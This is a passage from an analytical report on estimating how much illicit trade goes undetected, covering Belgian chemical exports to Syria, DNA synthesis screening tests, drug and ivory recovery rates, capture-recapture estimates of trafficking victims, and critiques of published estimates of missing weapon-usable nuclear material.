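The interception rate is 10%, but authorities seized the goods in 33% of the cases they knew about and in 60% of the cases that led to a conviction. If every seizure is on record, the share of known cases that ended in a seizure can't be lower than the interception rate, because the missing cases are all successful transfers. The share of convictions that involved a seizure can be lower, since it also depends on which cases prosecutors choose and win.

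Some convictions involve neither a seizure nor a delivery. Mohawk Global, an American customs broker, describes a Minnesota company that was fined $400,000 in 2008 for false statements in licence applications. The company wanted to sell seismic testing equipment to a buyer in India that it knew would probably use the equipment for nuclear purposes. Because the company applied for licences, officials had a chance to examine the sale in advance, so the case can't be used to estimate how often they catch exporters who never apply.

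Conspiracy convictions raise a similar problem because the crime is the agreement, whether or not the goods arrive. The US Department of Justice describes one case in which a man pleaded guilty to conspiring to export a cobalt and nickel powder to Iran. The powder has uses in missile production and nuclear work. The plea alone doesn't establish how much of the powder, if any, reached Iran.

In *Countries That Have Prosecuted WMD Export Control Violators*, Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London that studies illicit trade, maps the states known to have brought such cases. The group warns that the number of prosecutions does not measure how well a country's controls work.

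### Why chemical and biological goods have no incident database

The IAEA can run its database of nuclear incidents because nuclear and other radioactive materials are supposed to be under a regulator's control at all times. Plutonium found in a car is an incident whatever the driver intended. Most chemicals with weapons uses have no such status. A drum of isopropanol in a warehouse is not an incident, because the chemical is used as a disinfectant and paint solvent as well as to make the nerve agent sarin.

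The same shipment can be legal or illegal depending on its destination, its date and what the exporter knows about the buyer. About 95% of US exports need no licence. For many chemicals, a transfer becomes suspicious only when someone learns what the buyer plans to do, which may happen years later or never.

Radiation monitors can detect at least some nuclear material in passing lorries. A laboratory can identify a chemical sample, but no instrument can show whether isopropanol is bound for a paint factory or a weapons plant. A dangerous quantity of biological material can be very small, and because microbes multiply, the fraction recovered by weight means little.

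Several partial records do exist:

| Record | What it covers | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Lawful production and trade in listed chemicals | The treaty organisation and member states |
| Licence and customs refusals | Exports that officials turned down | The authorities, their foreign partners and occasionally the public |
| Trade statistics | Declared exports, by broad product code | Anyone |
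| Suppliers' reports of suspicious orders | Orders that a supplier could not clear | The supplier and the police |

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires member states to declare each year how much of certain chemicals they produce and trade. States send these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and can keep the details confidential. The declarations describe lawful activity, and isopropanol is not on the treaty's lists. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no comparable trade declarations.

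Licence refusals come closer to a record of failed attempts. Members of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological goods, confidentially tell one another which licences they have refused. But refusals are a poor sample of illicit attempts, because a firm that applies for a licence has disclosed its plans to officials.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA also keep useful records. In 2006 an early industry group worked out a procedure with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Members of its main successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), must keep screening results for at least eight years. Together these files would show how many orders companies questioned and how many they refused, but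 nobody seems to have published a total. Companies also find it hard to report a customer to the police when their business depends on customers' trust.

### Belgian chemicals for Syria, 2014 to 2016

One well-documented case involves chemical exports from Belgium to Syria and Lebanon. In September 2013 the European Union began to require a licence for exports to Syria of isopropanol at a purity of 95% or higher. According to Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018), the court summons listed 24 unlicensed shipments between May 2014 and December 2016. They contained 165 tonnes of isopropanol, 219 tonnes of acetone, 77 tonnes of methanol and 21 tonnes of dichloromethane. Of the isopropanol, 96 tonnes went to Syria and 69 to Lebanon. Some news reports give the isopropanol total as 168 tonnes, which readers can easily mistake for the amount that reached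 Syria.

VRT NWS's *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria* reports that Belgian customs noticed the missing licences only when the chemicals were already in Syria. The public learned of the case separately, after Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, found in United Nations trade statistics that Belgium was the only EU state still reporting such exports to Syria. Syrian Archive and the Belgian magazine Knack asked customs about this, and customs confirmed that it had begun a prosecution at the end of March 2018.

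Customs offered the chemical supplier, AAE Chemie, a settlement over the first part of the investigation, but the company turned it down. If it had accepted, at least some of the shipments might never have reached court, and a researcher counting prosecutions would have missed them.

The companies said that they had acted in good faith, had sold to the same private customers for over a decade, and had not known about the licence rule. They blamed an out-of-date customs information system and said that customs had checked every export to Syria and refused none of theirs. Belgium's interior minister, Jan Jambon, told lawmakers that false declarations had misled customs into thinking no licence was needed (VRT NWS, *How did Belgian companies flout embargo against Syria?*). Both accounts could be partly true, and customs let the goods through in both.

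In February 2019 an Antwerp court convicted all three companies. According to Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), the fines totalled more than €900,000, but most of that was conditional and the companies had to pay only about €200,000. One manager received a four-month suspended sentence and another a 12-month sentence.

It is unclear whether any of this was a weapons transfer. Customs said it had no sign that the isopropanol had been used to make sarin and knew of no use outside the paint industry. The exports were still a concern because the French foreign ministry found that Syria had tried to buy dozens of tonnes more after destroying its declared stock. Anyone compiling a database of chemical incidents would have to decide whether to record the Belgian exports as 24 incidents, as one, or as a licensing offence with no known link to weapons.

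Authorities stopped none of the 24 shipments, so the interception rate for this group was zero. Yet the case would look like a success in a table of prosecutions. A record of licence refusals would also make enforcement look more effective than it was. In October 2016, while the unlicensed shipments were still under way, Flemish authorities refused a licence for €1.93 million of other dual-use chemicals for Syria.

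The trade statistics help only a little in estimating the total. They show that Syria was sent about 1,280 tonnes of isopropanol and the closely related chemical propanol from 2014, with the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon the largest suppliers. Belgium's 96 tonnes would be about 7.5% of this. The other 92.5% was not necessarily illicit, because EU rules did not bind those exporters and the product code covers both chemicals at any purity. Even a complete record of the trade would therefore not show how many transfers were illicit.

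### Test orders for synthetic DNA

In biology, tests can partly make up for the lack of records. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Researchers who place test orders know how many attempts they made, whereas enforcement records don't show the total number of attempts.

In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill a test order, and the other two (5%) stopped it. Epstein and colleagues note that 12 of the 38 belonged to the IGSC, whose members commit to screening. If the 38 were a random sample of the industry, the share of all suppliers that would stop such an order could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

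The IGSC called the study misleading. It said the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratories, and that its members had screened the sequences and the customer correctly. This is a reasonable objection to treating 5% as the interception rate for criminals, since suppliers might have asked a stranger with no institution more questions. It is less convincing as a defence of the screening system, because 36 suppliers were still willing to provide material that the researchers thought should have caused concern.

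Tests of screening software have gone much better. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent software developers a blinded set of sequences, and every tool flagged more than 95% of the sequences of concern, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and two large DNA suppliers reported that some tools had missed harmful proteins redesigned with AI. After a software update, the tools missed 3%.

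These results are compatible with the 2024 test. NIST tested software on a standard set of sequences, while Edison and colleagues tested whole companies, including the staff who decide whether to trust a customer. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies in the field and found that their screening practices varied considerably. A tool that flags 95% of dangerous sequences will stop far fewer orders if staff approve most of the flagged ones, and it will stop none at a company that doesn't use it.

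A broader test could show which of these steps fails most often. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research partnership, planned one for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a test with several kinds of customers and sequences. No results appear to be public.

There is good reason to withhold details that could show malicious buyers which suppliers might let an order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) includes preventing this among the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, which also wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Publishing only industry-wide results would serve both aims.

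### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

US rules on screening changed twice within 18 months. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

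The new policy should produce much better data. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers to federally funded researchers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The software providers will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. NIST will also run its own tests of the software and the suppliers.

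These reports and tests could together give an estimate of the number of attempts. Suppose suppliers stop nine orders in a year that police judge to be malicious. If tests show that suppliers stop 90% of such orders, there were probably about ten attempts; if they stop 5%, there were probably about 180. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test orders resemble real malicious ones, and police would have to pick out the few malicious orders from a much larger number of legitimate ones.

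The policy also leaves out buyers without federal money. About 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Some suppliers may screen every customer anyway, but a supplier that sells only to private customers is not required to screen or report. An open letter in June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirement to all suppliers, and NTI urges Congress to merge them and pass the result in early 2027.

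Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain issued guidance in 2024, and the EU's proposed Biotech Act would legally require screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to persuade some foreign suppliers to screen even without a treaty. But if each government keeps its own reports of flagged orders, a buyer who tries suppliers in three countries could appear as three separate attempts, or as none if the suppliers have no duty to report.

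## How hidden flows are estimated in drugs, wildlife and human trafficking

Records of drug, ivory and human trafficking also leave out whatever the authorities missed. Researchers can estimate the missing part by measuring what users consume, what the source has lost, or how often the same people appear in separate records.

### Dividing seizures by consumption or production

Drug users leave evidence even when smugglers do not. They answer surveys, enter treatment and fail drug tests after arrest, and researchers use this to estimate how much of a drug a country consumes. If dealers' stocks stay about the same size, users consume whatever the authorities fail to seize, so

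recovery fraction = seizures ÷ (seizures + consumption)

If police seize 100 tonnes in a year and users consume 200, the recovery fraction is 33%.

Stanev and Fetter made this calculation for the United States from 2000 to 2010, using consumption estimates from RAND, an American research organisation. The recovery fraction was 24–43% for cocaine, 21–35% for marijuana, 8–21% for methamphetamine and 6–16% for heroin. By these estimates, Americans consumed 1.3–3.2 kg of cocaine for every kilogram of cocaine seized, and 5–16 kg of heroin for every kilogram of heroin seized.

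The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges. For cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine, the ranges reflect uncertainty only about the share of adult male arrests that involved a positive drug test. For marijuana, RAND's low estimate of consumption is the amount implied by a household survey, and its high estimate is double that.

These fractions describe a market of more than 15 years ago. Newer figures for cocaine compare seizures with world production. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that producers made 3,708 tonnes in 2023 and that authorities seized 2,275 tonnes, as the newspaper Dawn reported. Dividing seizures by production gives 61%, which is almost certainly too high because the production figure is for pure cocaine, while the seizures include whatever traffickers had mixed in. UNODC's *Drug Trafficking and Cultivation* (2026) lists purity in a separate table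 from seizures, and no single purity applies to both a shipment at a port and a bag on the street.

The next table shows how much the estimate depends on average purity. It also shows the result of dividing by 2022 production (about 2,770 tonnes), since some of the cocaine seized in 2023 was probably made the year before.

| Average purity of seizures | Pure cocaine seized (tonnes) | Share of 2023 production | Share of 2022 production |
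|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,275 | 61% | 82% |
| 80% | 1,820 | 49% | 66% |
| 60% | 1,365 | 37% | 49% |
| 40% | 910 | 25% | 33% |

The production estimate is also uncertain. UNODC attributed the 34% rise in 2023 partly to updated data on crop yields. If yields were already higher in 2022, the production figure for that year was too low and the last column is too high.

None of these percentages is an interception rate for smuggling. Cocaine that police take from a street dealer in Madrid counts as seized, although smugglers had already got it across the Atlantic.

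Changes in the ratio may be easier to trust than its level, because they only require purity and measurement methods to stay fairly constant. UNODC found in its report on 2021 that seizures had grown faster than production, according to ThePrint. Production has since risen again, according to the latest UN report, cited in IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026). Traffickers supplying Europe moved away from large shipments in 2024, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026). If officers find large loads more easily than small ones, this shift could lower the recovery fraction without any drop in enforcement effort.

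A seizure total alone is much less informative. The US Coast Guard seized a record 510,000 pounds of cocaine, about 231 tonnes, in fiscal year 2025. An official quoted in *Major Drug Busts* (2025) attributed the increase to additional resources in the region. The Coast Guard has also tracked a "removal rate" for cocaine on noncommercial vessels, which requires an estimate of the flow. But GAO reports that the service has been choosing new primary measures to better assess its performance.

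### Starting from what the source has lost

Researchers can estimate how many elephants poachers kill from carcasses and counts of surviving elephants, without knowing anything about the smugglers. Suppose poachers kill 30,000 elephants in a year and take an average of 6.7 kg of ivory from each, or 201 tonnes in all. If authorities seize 20 tonnes, the recovery fraction is about 10%. The same seizures would give a fraction of about 20% if poachers had killed half as many elephants.

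Stanev and Fetter used George Wittemyer and colleagues' model of African elephant deaths to estimate that authorities seized 4–19% of the ivory poached from 2010 to 2012. The range is based on an approximate 80% interval for the number of elephants killed illegally, so even if the model is sound, there is about a one in five chance that the true number was outside that interval. The seizure data came from a list of large seizures, which makes the estimated percentage somewhat too low. But some of the seized ivory may have come from stocks that traders built up before 2010.

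Despite these problems, the method gives an actual percentage, whereas the ivory trend model gives only changes relative to a base year.

Researchers have made similar estimates for guns and stolen art. Topher McDougal and colleagues estimated how many firearms people bought in the United States to traffic to Mexico. They found that the two countries' authorities seized 9–35% of those bought from 2010 to 2012. For stolen fine art, Stanev and Fetter cite recovery rates of 6–20%. Owners usually notice when a painting disappears, which makes the total easier to estimate.

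### Estimating from overlapping lists

Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 100 includes 20 marked fish. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, and the pond holds about 500. This method is called capture-recapture. Its formula is

total = (number in first sample × number in second sample) ÷ number in both

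For hidden groups of people, records from two agencies can replace the two catches. If the police and a charity each know of 100 trafficking victims, and 20 people are on both lists, the formula again gives an estimate of 500 victims. The lists contain 180 different people, so the dark figure is 320.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If the police refer victims to the charity, the overlap might rise to 40, and the estimate would fall to 250. If victims who trust the charity avoid the police, the overlap might be only 10, and the estimate would rise to 1,000.

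The estimate also depends on whether some people are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 1,000 victims, of whom 200 have a 50% chance of appearing on each list and 800 have a 5% chance. Each list will have about 140 names, with 52 on both, so the formula gives 377. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, prove that with two lists and a large population, this kind of variation always makes the estimate too low. With three or more lists, the estimate can be too high or too low.

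Multiple systems estimation extends the method to several lists and can allow for links between them. Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the British Home Office, used it in *Modern Slavery* (2014) to estimate the number of trafficking victims in the UK in 2013. Agencies had recorded 2,744 potential victims, of whom only 221 (8%) were on more than one list.

Applying the simple two-list formula to pairs of these lists shows why he needed a more elaborate model:

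| Lists compared | People on each | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 94 and 567 | 18 | 2,961 |
| Charities and police | 567 and 1,169 | 68 | 9,747 |
| Police and other government bodies | 1,169 and 807 | 81 | 11,647 |
| Charities and other government bodies | 567 and 807 | 25 | 18,303 |
| Police and the general public | 1,169 and 336 | 11 | 35,708 |

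The lists were not all independent. Silverman suggested that referrals of victims from local authorities to charities increase the overlap between their lists, while some charities are reluctant to share information with the government. Reports from the public often lack the details needed to match them with other records.

The model starts with the unknown number of people on no list and multiplies it by a factor for each list. Suppose 8,000 people are on no list, the police factor is 0.12 and the charity factor is 0.05. The model then predicts 960 people on the police list alone, 400 on the charity list alone, and 48 on both. In practice, analysts work backwards from the recorded numbers. If 96 people are on both lists instead of 48, either only 4,000 people are on no list, or the two lists are linked in a way that doubles the overlap. Overlaps with other lists help analysts choose between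 these explanations.

Silverman's final model included links between six of the ten possible pairs of lists. It gave a total of 11,313 victims, with a 95% confidence interval of 9,918 to 13,046. The Home Office published this as 10,000 to 13,000, and the figure became part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. If the estimate is right, agencies knew of about a quarter of the victims.

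### The dispute over the British estimate

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues argued in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019) that Silverman's interval was far too narrow. Silverman had kept only the links that the data clearly supported, then calculated the interval as if that choice were certain to be right. When Whitehead and colleagues included all ten links, the total hardly changed, at 11,233, but the interval widened to 6,155–20,761.

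They then tested Silverman's procedure on 10,000 simulated datasets in which the true dark figure was 8,432. Its estimates averaged 12,193, and its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39% of the time.

Their other main objection was that the model ignored links among three lists at once. Allowing for some of these reduced the total to 5,552, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485, entirely below the published range. Adding more links does not remove the need for an assumption about how people on no list resemble those on the lists. Binette and Steorts point out that this assumption cannot be tested with the data. Newer methods still depend on an assumption of this kind. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza war, assumes no link involving all the lists at once.

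*Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (Silverman, 2020) found other signs of instability. Two alternative methods gave central estimates of 22,000 to 23,000 for the British data, but both fell to about 11,000 or 12,000 without the reports from the public. With Dutch data, merging the two smallest of six lists raised the estimate from 60,300 to 146,000, even though the data still covered the same victims.

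In reply to his critics, Silverman cited a new interval that accounted for the uncertainty in choosing links. It ran from 9,300 to 14,300, only a little wider than the original, and the method behind it performed well in a small simulation. He also rejected a second simulation by the critics, in which the true dark figure was 648. He argued that this number was implausibly low, given how many victims came to light in later years. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to the simulation with 8,432 unseen victims.

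Binette and Steorts tested the method against known totals. In one test, they used a list of 94 potential victims recorded by British local authorities, 40 of whom were also on other lists. They hid the total and tried to estimate it from the overlaps among those 40. They ran similar tests with other British, Dutch and Australian lists. In the ten tests included in their summary, intervals from an updated version of Silverman's approach contained the true number 90% of the time.

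They called the results encouraging. But everyone in these tests had already come to some agency's attention, so the tests provide little evidence about victims whom no agency is likely to meet. Binette and Steorts found that estimates were only about half the true total in a theoretical example where people's chances of being listed varied moderately.

Whitehead and colleagues recommended using the recorded count instead, adjusted for known changes in detection. Silverman answered that when the count rises, nobody can tell whether crime has increased or detection has improved. Seizure counts have the same problem. In the published discussion of the 2020 paper, Ian Diamond of Britain's statistics office praised the work and suggested wider uses, but his colleague Helen Ross said the office did not intend to use the method for modern slavery.

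Most of the models in this dispute estimate that there were two to eight times as many victims as were recorded. This is fairly good evidence that agencies missed many people, but the estimates vary so widely that they give little support to a range as narrow as 10,000 to 13,000.

### Catching the same person twice

At a border, a single agency's records can serve as both samples, because some of the people whom officers catch and send home try again. As the 2009 survey figures showed, the share caught again is not enough on its own. The full calculation is

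interception rate = share caught again ÷ share who try again

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has published data relevant to both shares, summarised by the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours lower immigration. Over 30% of the people caught in 2006 had been caught before, compared with just over 10% in 2016. If everyone tried again, this would mean the interception rate had fallen by about two-thirds.

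But migrants' plans had changed too. In surveys, 10% said in 2006 that they were unlikely to try again within 90 days, and about 60% said so in 2016. If all the others did try again, the calculation becomes:

| Year | Caught again | Tried again | Interception rate | Successful crossings per 1,000 catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 30% | 90% | 33% | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 3,000 |

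Most of the apparent fall disappears. The remaining difference is too small to mean much, because people do not always follow the plans they report in surveys, and those who try again may be better or worse at avoiding capture than first-time crossers.

Penalties should also affect how many people try again, but this is disputed. Border officials argued that expelling migrants without punishment during the COVID-19 pandemic encouraged repeat crossings. TRAC (2022), a research group that analyses government records, found no significant increase in the share of arrests involving repeat crossers.

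In its model of unlawful entries, DHS assumes that officers catch every family that crosses. According to GAO, the department eventually showed how this assumption affected its results, but gave the statistical uncertainty for only one of the four measures based on the model.

### What weapons transfers lack

Consumption estimates have no real equivalent for weapon-usable nuclear material. Drug users need new supplies every few days, whereas someone who buys plutonium can keep it for decades without using it or telling anyone. Consumption of chemicals such as isopropanol can be measured, but nearly all of it is lawful, and a weapons programme's purchases could be smaller than the error in the total. A biological attack might reveal that someone had obtained a pathogen, but not how many others had.

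The source-loss method does somewhat better, and it nearly works for licensed radioactive sources because owners can count them and report thefts. It fails for bulk nuclear material because the known gaps in national nuclear accounts are far larger than the amount needed for a bomb. Chemical plants have a similar problem, since a few missing tonnes can look like ordinary losses or measurement error. In biology there may be no loss to measure, because a laboratory can regrow whatever a thief takes.

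Nuclear smugglers also rarely come to the authorities' attention twice, because those who are caught usually lose their material and go to prison. The Armenian courier caught in 2003 and identified as a supplier in 2010 is an exception. Stanev and Fetter therefore had to devise a substitute for recaptures before they could apply the method to nuclear material.

Comparing the ITDB with the DSTO would not solve this problem, because both contain only detected incidents. At best, their overlap could help estimate how many detected incidents are missing from both. Even that estimate would be doubtful, because the DSTO takes some of its cases from official reports, so the two lists are not independent.

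Lists are more promising for dual-use goods and synthetic DNA, where the same buyer may approach several suppliers or governments. Licence refusals, suppliers' reports of suspicious orders and prosecution files could serve as separate lists if someone matched the names. Confidentiality need not prevent matching. For the British trafficking data, one person saw the details and matched the cases, and Silverman received only the totals. But governments already share some refusals, so the lists would not be independent. The most careful buyers would also be the least likely to appear on any list, which could make the estimate much too low.

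*Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures* (2024) describes another variant, in which researchers place a known number of their own people, or "plants", among the group they want to count. This requires neither a second list nor an estimate of the total. If the survey finds 30 of 50 plants, it has found about 60% of the group, so a count of 300 other people would imply a true total of 500. The method works only if the plants are as easy to find as the rest of the group. For weapons goods, the plants would be test shipments or test orders.

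## Statistical estimates of the nuclear material still missing

In 2017 Stanev and Fetter estimated how much weapon-usable material remains outside government control. From their list of 21 seizures, which totaled about 20 kg, they concluded that another 90 to 250 kg was missing, with a best estimate of 180 kg. They had found no earlier estimate in the open literature, and no one seems to have published a reply or a later estimate.

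The methods all estimate what share of the material authorities have recovered. If the roughly 20 kg on record is 20% of the total, the total is 100 kg and 80 kg is missing. If it is 5%, 380 kg is missing. When the share is low, a small error in it greatly changes the estimate of missing material.

Williams and Woessner made a looser version of this argument in *The Real Threat of Nuclear Smuggling* (Scientific American, January 1996). They noted that police seized at most 40% of the drugs entering the United States and had less practice at stopping uranium than marijuana. In their view, only a fool would believe that authorities were stopping more than 80% of the nuclear trade. They didn't convert these percentages into a weight, but with 20 kg seized, a recovery fraction of 40% would leave 30 kg missing and one of 80% would leave 5 kg.

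### Borrowing a recovery fraction from other trades

The first method begins with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible answer is before anyone looks at the data. The simplest, a uniform prior, treats every recovery fraction from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Under this prior, there is a 75% chance that the 20 kg seized is more than a quarter of the total, which would mean less than 60 kg is missing. In general, the probability that less than X kg is missing is X ÷ (X + 20).

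Two of the four values that Stanev and Fetter print do not fit this formula.

| Probability that less than this amount is missing | Published | From the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 kg | 20 kg |
| 75% | 60 kg | 60 kg |
| 90% | 120 kg | 180 kg |
| 96% | 200 kg | 480 kg |

The published figures of 120 kg and 200 kg correspond to probabilities of 86% and 91%. The error doesn't affect the final range, which doesn't use the uniform prior, but it understates the severity of the bad outcomes.

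The uniform prior assumes a 10% chance that authorities have recovered less than a tenth of the material, and nothing in the nuclear record supports that figure. Stanev and Fetter are therefore too generous when they describe the prior as unbiased because it assumes only that recovery is random.

The main version of the estimate replaces the uniform prior with one based on recovery rates in the drug, ivory, gun and stolen art trades. Estimates of those rates range from 6–10% at the low end to 35–45% at the high end, so the analysis uses four curves, each with about a tenth of its probability below the low end and about a tenth above the high end. The curves have average recovery fractions between 19% and 26%. They give a 50% chance that less than 65–95 kg is missing, a 75% chance of less than 105–165 kg, and a 90% chance of less than 180–320 kg.

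This method uses nuclear records only for the 20 kg of recovered material. The estimated share recovered comes entirely from other goods, so the result is only as reliable as the comparison. Stanev and Fetter cite J. D. Foss, who compared nuclear smuggling with art theft and found that both involve small, well-guarded objects, very few buyers and many hoaxes. Using only the recovery rates for art, 6–20%, would imply that 80 to 313 kg is missing.

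The comparison could overestimate or underestimate the recovery rate for nuclear material. A plant may overlook a loss that a painting's owner would report, making recovery less likely. But most known uranium thieves, unlike drug dealers, had no regular customers, and looking for a buyer exposed them.

### Reading the interception rate from yearly variation

The second method does without other trades and looks at how much the number of seizures varies from year to year. Suppose smugglers make exactly 24 attempts every year. If authorities stop them all, the yearly count never changes. If they stop a quarter, the count averages six but moves up and down by luck. Statisticians measure this movement by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. With a fixed number of attempts, the variance gets closer to the mean as the share caught gets smaller, which gives

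interception rate = 1 − variance ÷ mean

Seizures of weapon-usable material are too few for this method, so Stanev and Fetter used their 22-year Black Sea series for all radioactive material, which averages six seizures a year. Its variance is 8.1, so the formula gives an interception rate of −35%, which is impossible. Leaving out 1994, which had 15 seizures, reduced the mean to 5.6 and the variance to 4.3, giving a rate of about 24%. At that rate, the 20 kg seized would leave about 60 kg still missing.

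They accept that dropping the busiest year artificially lowers the variance. The remaining 21 years are also too few to establish much. Even if the true rate were close to zero, chance alone would produce a variance this far below the mean about one time in four.

To avoid dropping a year, they grouped all 22 years into random pairs and corrected for the excess variation. The pairs averaged 12 seizures, with a typical standard deviation of 3.88, or a variance of about 15. Pairing years at random does not, on average, change the ratio of variance to mean, and here the ratio stayed above 1. They therefore multiplied the model's predicted variation by an inflation factor calculated from the same data. This gave slightly under 100 attempts per two years and an interception rate of about 15%, which leaves about 110 kg missing.

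The figures are inconsistent, because twelve seizures out of nearly 100 attempts is a rate of 12% or 13%, and a rate of 15% would need 80 attempts. The inflation factor has a worse problem. As printed, its square is the observed variance divided by the mean, while the model's variance is the mean multiplied by (1 − rate). Their product is the observed variance times (1 − rate), which can equal the observed variance only when the rate is zero. The published 15% must therefore depend on a step missing from the printed formulas.

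Even a clean calculation would work only if the number of attempts were nearly constant from year to year. If attempts instead varied at random, as independent events do, an average of 24 attempts a year with a quarter caught would produce seizures with a mean and variance of 6, and so would an average of 600 with 1% caught. The two cases could not be told apart from yearly counts. Stanev and Fetter concede in a note that this more realistic model would invalidate their formula. Nobody would expect smuggling attempts around the Black Sea in the 1990s to have varied less than chance alone would produce, so this method deserves very little weight.

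It also assumes that weapon-usable material is intercepted at the same rate as radioactive material in general. HEU gives off little radiation, so its rate should be lower if radiation monitors accounted for many of the seizures. Smugglers who know what HEU is worth will presumably also take more care with it. On the other hand, police and intelligence services put much more effort into investigating an offer of bomb material than a stolen gauge.

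### Matching seizures to a common source

Smugglers rarely get caught twice, so Stanev and Fetter looked for material that did. If two seizures contain uranium from the same source, they count the first as a capture and the second as a recapture. They allowed one such event, the Paris seizure of 2001, because the uranium matched the sample from Rousse. Their formula, as printed, is

total = S + (f₁² − sum of Z²) ÷ 2f₂

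Here S is the number of captures (21), f₁ is the number of cases without a recapture (20), f₂ is the number of recaptures (1), and Z is the number of unrepeated cases in each year. The squares of the yearly Z values add up to 64, so the total should be 21 + (400 − 64) ÷ 2, or 189 items.

The published total is 105, which a denominator of 2(f₂ + 1) reproduces exactly (21 + 336 ÷ 4 = 105). That denominator is a standard adjustment for small samples, and Stanev and Fetter's printed formula for the uncertainty also contains f₂ + 1, so they probably made the right calculation and misprinted the formula for the total. They remark that their formula gives an infinite total when there are no recaptures, as it should, but this is true only of the printed version, since the adjusted one gives about 209.

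The choice of one recapture affects the estimate more than the misprint does. The next table shows the results for up to three recaptures, assuming that missing items weigh the same on average as seized ones.

| Recaptures | Total items | Share seized | Missing | Total, formula as printed | Missing, formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 20% | 80 kg | 189 | 160 kg |
| 2 | 71 | 30% | 47 kg | 96 | 71 kg |
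| 3 | 54 | 39% | 31 kg | 65 | 42 kg |

Stanev and Fetter call a single recapture the most conservative assumption and give the total of 71 in a note. There is good evidence for more recaptures, since the Chisinau uranium came from the same source and the Georgian and Czech cases probably add other matches. Strictly, Chisinau would be a third capture of one source, which the formula does not account for, so the lower rows are rough. They still suggest that this method's estimate of missing material falls as the forensic evidence improves.

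The uncertainty is large in any case. With one recapture, the standard deviation is about 70 items on a total of 105.

A more basic difficulty is that two ampoules from one cache are different items with a shared origin, rather than one item caught twice. The overlap can therefore help estimate the number of sources, but the number of packages also depends on how many each source sent out. Twenty-one seizures form 210 possible pairs. If one pair matches, the chance that any two packages share a source is roughly 1 in 210. That would imply about 211 packages if every source sent out two, and about 1,900 if every source sent out ten. The second figure would mean nearly two tonnes of material, which is hard to believe, but the seizure data do not rule it out.

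### Allowing for packages larger than any seized

Stanev and Fetter first estimated the missing kilograms by multiplying the number of missing items by the average seizure of 0.95 kg. Seizures vary widely in size, however, and the median is only about 80 grams. Their list includes a milligram of plutonium from Karlsruhe, which counts as one item in the capture-recapture total, as does 4.5 kg of HEU.

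No seizure on the list is heavier than 5 kg, but larger packages may exist, and a sample of 21 could easily miss them. To allow for this, Stanev and Fetter used a method that Alan Turing and Irving Good developed for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and five of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 5%.

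The estimate for seizures uses one-kilogram weight classes in place of species. Fourteen seizures weighed under 1 kg, three weighed 1–2 kg, two weighed 2–3 kg, one weighed 3–4 kg and one weighed 4–5 kg. Two classes contain only one seizure each, so the chance that the next package falls outside all five classes is 2 in 21, or 9.5%. A simple curve fitted to the same seizures gives a 0.2% chance of a package over 5 kg.

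They then adjusted the curve so that 9.5% of packages weigh more than 5 kg. The average package on the new curve weighs 2.13 kg, which is 2.24 times the observed average. Multiplying the best estimate of 80 kg missing by this factor gives about 180 kg.

The result depends on the width of the classes. With two-kilogram classes, only one class has a single member, and the estimated chance of a heavier package falls to 4.8%. With three-kilogram classes, no class has a single member, and the estimate falls to zero. Stanev and Fetter chose one-kilogram classes because they gave a reasonably smooth distribution, which is a fair but not a strong reason.

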